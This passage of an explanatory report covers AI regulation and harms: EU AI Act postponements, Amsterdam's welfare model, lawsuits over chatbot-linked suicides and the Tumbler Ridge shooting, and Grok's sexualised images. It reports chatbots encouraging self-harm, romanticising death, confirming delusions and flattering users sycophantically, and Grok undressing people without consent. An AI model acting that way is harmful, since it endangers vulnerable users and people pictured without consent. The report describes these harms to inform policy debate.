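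Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They have to describe what the system is for, how long and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will supervise it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Answering these questions in 2013 would have required the tax authority to consider what its nationality indicator would do to foreign parents. But an agency writes its own assessment and only has to notify a regulator of the result. Because the assessment concerns the use of the AI system, an agency could also complete it without questioning a repayment rule that applies to everyone.

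EU leaders had already asked for a European approach to AI in 2017, so the scandals cannot explain why the EU decided to legislate. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The political scientist Regine Paul, who studied Commission documents and interviewed experts, concluded in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2023) that the Commission used its risk categories to create a competitive European market with trust as its trademark. Her conclusion agrees with Metzinger's account of the motives behind the 2019 guidelines.

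However, the Act's market language is weaker evidence of lawmakers' motives than it seems. The EU has no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to harmonise national rules for the single market. Lawmakers would have needed much the same wording even if they had cared only about victims.

Revelations are more likely to have influenced particular provisions. Benefit decisions were already on the high-risk list in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, when the Dutch affair was recent news, though the timing alone does not prove a connection. The proposal did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. In June 2022 members of the European Parliament formally questioned the Commission about the Dutch scandal, institutional racism and algorithms, and a year later Parliament added the requirement to its version of the law. Amnesty International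 had by then been calling for something similar for almost two years. But the European expert group's voluntary checklist had included a question about effects on fundamental rights in 2019, before the scandal was well known abroad. The scandal probably helped to make considering those effects a legal duty.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table shows the status of the Act's main parts.

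| Part of the AI Act | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| Original prohibitions, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Prohibitions on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
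| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, education, jobs and policing | postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | postponed to 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the dates for the new prohibitions and the stand-alone systems. The chatbot and deepfake rules kept their original date, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. The fundamental rights impact assessment is one of the postponed duties, so EU law does not yet require a benefits agency to carry one out, almost six years after the Dutch cabinet fell.

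Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards and guidelines are ready first. Missing standards are a real problem for companies, which cannot easily prove that their training data are good enough if nobody has specified what that means. They are a weaker reason to postpone the impact assessment, because even without a technical standard a public body can describe whom its system might harm.

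Benefit claimants still have legal protection during the delay. The Dutch regulator acted against the tax authority under data protection law, and the court stopped SyRI under the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950. Existing law prohibited much of what went wrong, but nobody enforced it in time. The new duties would mainly require agencies to look for such problems in advance.

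### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had already tried to do this voluntarily. After the benefits scandal, the city wanted a model for checking welfare applications that was neither secret nor biased, Trouw reports. Caseworkers normally check applications for mistakes and pass doubtful ones to an investigator. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to replicate that first screening, according to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the code and data. Applications it flagged were not automatically rejected.

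The city avoided several of the tax authority's mistakes. Smart Check used 15 characteristics and left out sensitive ones such as nationality, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment.

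Even so, the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants, although it did not use nationality. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. For example, if past investigations had marked migrants as suspicious too often, those cases can be given less weight.

The correction appeared to work in tests, but when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. A correction fitted to old cases can fail when new applicants differ from them, and chance can also affect the results of a small pilot. Smart Check also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people without cause, but the pilot gave it no reason to expect this, so it ended the project.

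Some critics had objected to the idea itself. Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was astonished to learn that it planned to score every welfare applicant. A council that represents benefit recipients also opposed the model. Research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* suggests that safeguards may not persuade benefit recipients to accept such systems. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI decisions only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of them.

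Amsterdam's safeguards exposed the model's unfairness before regular use began, but did not remove it. The tax authority had used nationality for at least two and a half years without checking for unfairness. It is less certain that applicants in Amsterdam are now better off, because the work went back to caseworkers, and the bias in the model's first version may well have come from their earlier decisions.

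Checking for bias also requires the kind of data that can be used to discriminate. The tax authority broke the law by using nationality to select parents, but Amsterdam needed to know which applicants were migrants to find the bias against them. The July 2026 amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make tests like Amsterdam's easier, provided that agencies keep test data away from the officials who select people for investigation.

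## Chatbots and image generators, 2024 to 2026: new harms and a faster legal response

Officials operated the software that affected the defendants scored by COMPAS and the parents selected by the Dutch tax authority. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people began using generative AI (systems that produce text or pictures on request) themselves, often in private. Some people in a mental health crisis talked to a chatbot for months, and some of them died. Other users made sexual pictures of people without their consent. Lawmakers acted on these harms faster than they had on risk scores, though researchers had warned about both kinds of harm years earlier.

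### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to artificial characters, most of them designed by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that his long and intimate conversations with the characters had led to his death.

Character.AI argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead, saying she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She also allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product, as long as the claim concerned its design and not the ideas in the conversations. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026 the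 company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.ai. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) describes newly unredacted passages of the lawsuit about 2025 conversations, some allegedly with children, in which characters encouraged users to starve or hurt themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safety measures.

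Days later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but it had also struggled to earn money, as Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may therefore have hastened a failure that was coming anyway.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over his suicide. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argued that OpenAI already had the technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

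OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards the same day and acknowledged that its existing ones could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. In court it denied causing Raine's death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts of the messages can be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say harmful things in between.

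A San Francisco judge joined 13 such cases for shared pretrial proceedings in January 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. By December there were 33. One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as his philosophy mentor and romanticised death, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the conversations had convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

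The cases depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it outside the strict rules for defective products. The families answer that OpenAI chose to give the chatbot an emotionally intimate manner, a design decision like a car maker's choice of where to put the fuel tank. Their lawyers would still have to show that the design contributed to each death. The chat logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but not what would have happened without it, and people in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger.

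Other suits involve harm to third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and the plaintiffs in the suits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions about her. OpenAI tried and failed to end one of these suits, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for several weeks after his former girlfriend sued (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued.

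State governments have sued on different grounds, which don't require proof that a chatbot caused a particular death. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly accusing it of telling the public that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states also accuse the company of encouraging dependency through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The states modelled some of their claims on earlier suits against Meta over social media.

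### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Later that month the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI's safety system had flagged her conversations about gun violence. The company had closed her account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had then opened another.

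The victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province have filed 41 lawsuits in California, alleging that OpenAI's reviewers recommended contacting the Canadian police and that managers refused. British Columbia alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call" could have prevented the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI says it concluded at the time that the threat did not meet its threshold for a report. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

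Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the cases. It argued that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It makes the same no-duty argument in a Florida case about a university shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

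The comparison with books is somewhat persuasive against claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It is much less so against the claim that employees read an alarming conversation and managers decided not to report it, because that decision was not speech to a user. OpenAI's other defences are also hard to reconcile. In San Francisco it argues that ChatGPT is a service, so OpenAI does not have a manufacturer's duties, but here it denies having the duties of the professional whose service ChatGPT allegedly imitated.

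A general duty to report would expose harmless users' private conversations to the police. Suppose that 100 out of a billion users are planning an attack, and that a screening program catches all of them but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless users. Police would receive about 10,000 false reports along with the 100 correct ones, because attackers are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces mostly wrong flags. This is a good reason against automatic reports, but it does not explain why managers would overrule staff who had read the conversation.

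It is also uncertain what the police would have done. Officers already knew the household and had once removed guns from the home and later returned them. OpenAI has argued in court that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the local police, mental health care and gun regulation.

British Columbia's premier said that OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

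The court has not yet decided whether the cases can go to trial, but on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that one central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Outsiders will be able to check evidence that only OpenAI, the other parties and a few journalists have seen so far.

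### How common crises are, and whether chatbots help

Lawsuits can show that a harm is possible but not how often it happens. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a typical year, so any service this large will have many such users.

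Many young people say chatbots help them. A 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, found that 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and 93 percent of those found the advice helpful. In an earlier study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Both studies rely on what users reported, and people can rate advice as helpful when it only flatters them.

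Controlled evidence is better for chatbots built for therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults to use one called Therabot or join a waiting list. Depressed users' symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than symptoms fell among people on the waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for ordinary users of ChatGPT.

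OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week experiment on general chatbots with 981 people and found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have chosen to talk more.

This evidence makes it hard to defend a rule that chatbots end every conversation about suicide. Such a rule might have protected Habib, but it would also cut off people who have told nobody else. The dispute is better understood as one about how to design chatbots, including how they should respond when the same user returns to the subject night after night.

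### The Grok images

People who appear in sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos) often have no dealings with the company whose software made the fakes. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that others had posted. Grok published many of the results as public replies, so the women's followers could see them.

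The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok produced on X in eleven days. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on about 100 pictures in the sample. A New York Times analysis of nine days, which used a different definition, found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Neither count shows how many of the people were real and had not consented, because the Center did not examine the users' requests and some pictures may have shown invented people.

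X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later, X said it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and blamed users for illegal requests. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown did not consent. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 when they tried again later that month.

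Regulators moved within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Ofcom and the Commission could start so quickly because they relied on existing laws about online platforms, which legislators had spent years writing for other problems.

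Sexual deepfakes were already widespread. In 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said somebody had made, shared or threatened to share such images of them. The true figure could be higher, because victims may not know that an image exists.

### From revelation to rule

The table shows the time from a prominent revelation to the date a rule took effect. All five rules are in force as of December 2026.

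| Rule | What it does | Revelation | In force | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's AI companion law | Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to a machine | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | 5 November 2025 | 12 months |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Adds break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors, and lets injured users sue | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 14 months |
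| US Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request | Fake nudes of pupils in Texas and New Jersey, October 2023 | Crime: 19 May 2025. Removal duty: 19 May 2026 | 19 and 31 months |
| British offence of creating intimate images | Makes it a crime to create, or ask for, such an image of an adult without consent | Grok, December 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 6 weeks |
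| Amendment to the EU's AI Act | Prohibits AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or sexual images of children | Grok, December 2025 | 2 December 2026 | 11 months |

There is strong evidence that revelations of harm caused the new rules in California and the EU. Garcia campaigned for the California bill, which a state senator introduced three months after she sued. The European Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act, published in November 2025, did not ban such image generators. Parliament and the member states added a ban after the Grok affair. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for benefits systems, which the Dutch scandal had helped to inspire.

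The British interval is misleading because Parliament had passed the law creating the offence in June 2025, six months before the Grok affair, and the government hurried to bring it into force after the affair. The starting date also matters for the Take It Down Act, which took more than seven years counted from 2017, when journalists first reported on pornographic deepfakes. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of the 14,678 deepfake videos it located online were pornography made without consent. Most of the early victims were actresses and singers, and Congress acted only after schoolgirls and their parents came to Washington.

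Rules made quickly can also have gaps. The Take It Down Act defines intimate images by nudity or sexual acts, so it would not cover many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis. California's governor signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the operator could rule out certain foreseeable harms. He feared the bill would in effect ban minors from using such tools, and his concern has some merit because there is evidence that some minors benefit from them.

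### What the older principles covered

Concern about emotional attachment to chatbots dates to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he wrote that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. "Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 that readers supply the meaning in fluent text. The European expert group came closest to the issue raised in the later lawsuits when, in its voluntary checklist of 2019, it asked developers whether their system encourages people to develop attachment and empathy towards it.

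In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. A month later, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had talked for weeks with a chatbot about climate change. The regulator could act before that report because data protection law gave it the power to issue such orders, which ethical principles do not provide.

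The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed were less useful on sexual images. They mentioned consent mainly as a user's agreement to data collection, which does not cover a woman whose photograph a stranger gives to Grok, because she is not the user and nobody asks for her agreement. Making a sexual image of her plainly violates principles such as privacy and dignity, but few of the guidelines mentioned dignity, and a company could endorse both principles without deciding what its image generator should not make.

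Researchers have since found ways to measure these problems. Safety researchers at Anthropic had studied sycophancy in 2023, before the best-known lawsuits. Myra Cheng and colleagues later found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming others. Participants who received flattering answers became less willing to repair a quarrel but trusted the model more. Training a chatbot on users' ratings may therefore make it worse for them.

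In another study, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. The chatbots mostly handled the least and most dangerous questions as clinicians would, but were inconsistent on those in between. Single questions are an easier test than the months of conversation described in the lawsuits. OpenAI has said its safeguards can weaken in such long conversations.

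Research on image generators moved from their output to their training data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to pictures that developers had used to train popular image generators. The dataset's publisher withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024, but models already trained on the original version remained in circulation.

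## Do principles change practice? Evidence from developers, companies, employers and researchers

Almost all the guidelines of the late 2010s were voluntary, so they could prevent harm only if developers and their employers acted on them. The difference between an organisation's principles and its practice is called the principle-practice gap. Google's record since 2018 suggests that the gap can be wide, but one company's record is limited evidence about others. Studies of software developers, large companies, employers and AI researchers provide broader evidence, though their quality varies widely.

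### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The best-known theoretical argument against relying on principles comes from Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He noted that AI guidelines were converging on principles much like those of medical ethics. He argued that medical principles do influence doctors, but that medicine has four things AI development lacks.

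One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors and patients share an aim, which is for the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. A company that sells risk scores to courts has duties to its shareholders and customers, but the defendant being scored is not a shareholder or a customer.

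Medicine also has a long professional history, in which abuses repeatedly led to stricter norms. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about a federal law on research in 1974. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition of defining good work.

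The third advantage is a set of tested methods for applying principles. A hospital doctor rarely reasons directly from "do no harm", because it has already been turned into specific policies through ethics committees and earlier cases. Developers usually have to decide for themselves what "fairness" requires, and the COMPAS dispute showed that two reasonable answers can conflict. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, without commercial pressure.

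Finally, doctors are accountable for negligence, which can lead to a malpractice suit or the loss of their licence. The ACM can expel a member who violates its code, but programmers do not need a licence, so an expelled member can carry on working. Mittelstadt suggested that licensing start with developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police.

The comparison explains why principles might fail, but it can't show which of the four advantages matters most, because medicine has all of them. AI developers are also more accountable than they were in 2019. Mittelstadt wrote that principles could count as a success if they led to a legal framework with clear duties towards the people affected. The EU's AI Act partly does this, although lawmakers have postponed many of its duties.

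Some philosophers defend principles by arguing that they shape a profession's culture. Many doctors once assumed they knew best, and the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped change that attitude, although the principle is too vague to settle a hard case. Culture also affects how well rules work. If a hospital requires patients to sign a consent form, a doctor who believes in autonomy will explain the options, while one who sees the form as a nuisance will just collect the signature.

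On this view, companies need both laws and principles. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns changes that take years. Mittelstadt's argument is easier to test, because it implies that giving developers a code without enforcing it should change little.

### Developers: the ACM code experiment

In 2018 the ACM was revising its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. It described the code as a basis for ethical decisions, and *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether developers use it that way. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards.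 The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

Everyone then read 11 vignettes, short descriptions of a dilemma, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. Seven came from questions that programmers posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students. In one vignette, the developer could take code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut diesel cars' emissions only when it detected an official test.

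The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. To check whether students had ignored the code, McNamara and colleagues left out those who had neither opened the full text nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page, and still found no effect.

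However, with groups of about 50 people, an experiment can reliably detect only a large effect, roughly 27 percentage points in a choice between two actions. It could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to such a statement. The employer was imaginary too, so participants faced no real pressure from it. Developers might forget the code under a real deadline, or they might cite it if they were actually ordered to cheat.

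McNamara and colleagues list several studies outside computing in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) cited by Mittelstadt found that merely having a code has no detectable effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes do have an effect when organisations make them part of their culture and actively enforce them. This agrees with both Mittelstadt's point about accountability and the claim that principles work through culture.

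Nineteen students in the experiment mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them would have written the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 students would have. A real scandal may therefore influence developers more than a list of principles does. But the experiment did not randomly assign knowledge of the story, and students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, too few to check whether the result holds for them as a group.

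### Companies: what they publish and what their staff report

A code cannot influence employees who don't know about it. In the Institute of Business Ethics' employee survey *Ethics at Work*, 30 percent knew of AI ethics guidelines at their workplace, while 71 percent knew of written standards for business conduct in general. Awareness of AI guidelines ranged from 17 percent in Japan to 68 percent in India. The survey covered more than 12,000 people in 16 countries, according to the institute's *An Ethical Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The figures do not distinguish companies without guidelines from those that have them but haven't told their staff.

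Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) is the broadest study of what companies say about AI, covering 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors. The researchers collected public documents such as annual reports and privacy policies, and used a language model to fill in a questionnaire from them, based on UNESCO's Recommendation. The model was supposed to record only what a document explicitly stated. Analysts checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

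| What companies report | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| AI training for staff | 31% |
| Structured AI training with comprehensive coverage | 12% |
| A strategy aligned with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| No impact assessment for AI | 72% |

These figures measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company may test its systems carefully and publish nothing about it, or publish a policy that nobody follows. The figures therefore don't show that 72 percent of companies never assess the effects of their AI. The researchers coded missing information as "insufficient" and did not assume that the practice was absent.

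Comparing the rows is more informative because the figures come from the same companies' documents. Companies were three and a half times as likely to report an AI strategy as a policy on human oversight. There may be good reasons for some of this difference, since investors ask about strategy and a company that uses AI only to filter spam has little need for an oversight policy. But a company that presents AI as central to its future has less excuse for not explaining who supervises the AI.

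*Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) comes closer to measuring what organisations do. It reports that three quarters had adopted AI use policies, but fewer than half monitored their systems for accuracy or misuse. A use policy is cheap to write and may do no more than tell employees what they can paste into a chatbot. Monitoring requires staff and money for as long as the system runs.

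Interviews help explain why companies adopt principles more readily than they act on them. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many described companies that acted mainly under pressure from the press or regulators. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) talked to employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention before a product launch, partly because their companies rewarded what they could measure and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

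More recent interviews suggest the obstacles remain. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist, interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to add but could not. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Vlasceanu concludes that more training for individual engineers will not help unless companies change what they reward. Mittelstadt similarly warned in 2019 that treating ethics as individual conduct draws attention away from organisations and their business models.

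The Institute of Business Ethics and the company Acteon interviewed senior managers in ethics, AI and technology roles about how their staff use generative AI. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports that some of them had no clear way to check what employees were doing, and many worried that too little training covered how to judge AI output critically.

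Both diagnoses can be right, because they concern different people. An employee who copies a chatbot's answer into a report without checking it may well need training, while an engineer who has already noticed an unfair decision needs the authority to fix it. But both studies rely on interviews, and few people tell an interviewer that a principle failed because of them.

Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethics-focused jobs, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 percent of "responsible tech" positions in 2021 to 8 percent in 2025, while technical compliance jobs came to dominate. Unless the total number of positions grew more than sevenfold, the number of ethics jobs also fell. Compliance staff may have more influence than ethicists did, because they can point to a legal duty, but they have less reason to object to a product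 that is harmful but legal.

### Employers: Amazon's hiring tool and New York's audit law

Amazon gave up a hiring tool after its own engineers found bias in it. Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team at the company had worked since 2014 on software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team had trained it on ten years of job applications to Amazon, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the software favoured men for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

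The engineers corrected the software's treatment of these terms but could not rule out that it would find other signs of an applicant's sex. It already favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

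Amazon ended the project well before the public heard of it, so bad publicity cannot have caused the decision. Ethics may not have been the main reason either, since Reuters reported that the software often recommended unqualified people and that executives had lost hope in it. As in Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the tool was not very useful, so Amazon gave up little by abandoning it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a company does when a biased tool makes money.

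New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools in employment decisions to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. The city began to enforce it in July 2023.

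The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool selects candidates for interviews, the ratio is

impact ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. Women's selection rate divided by men's is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it. Lawmakers were relying on publicity to make employers improve.

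Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The investigators found published audits from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. A tool whose score is one of several factors may not be covered, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools are. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law.

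A later state review suggests that some employers had not complied with the law. The New York State Comptroller examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

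One reason, according to the comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), is that city officials had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Officials cannot rely on complaints instead, because rejected candidates seldom know that software screened them. The department received only two complaints in the two years under review.

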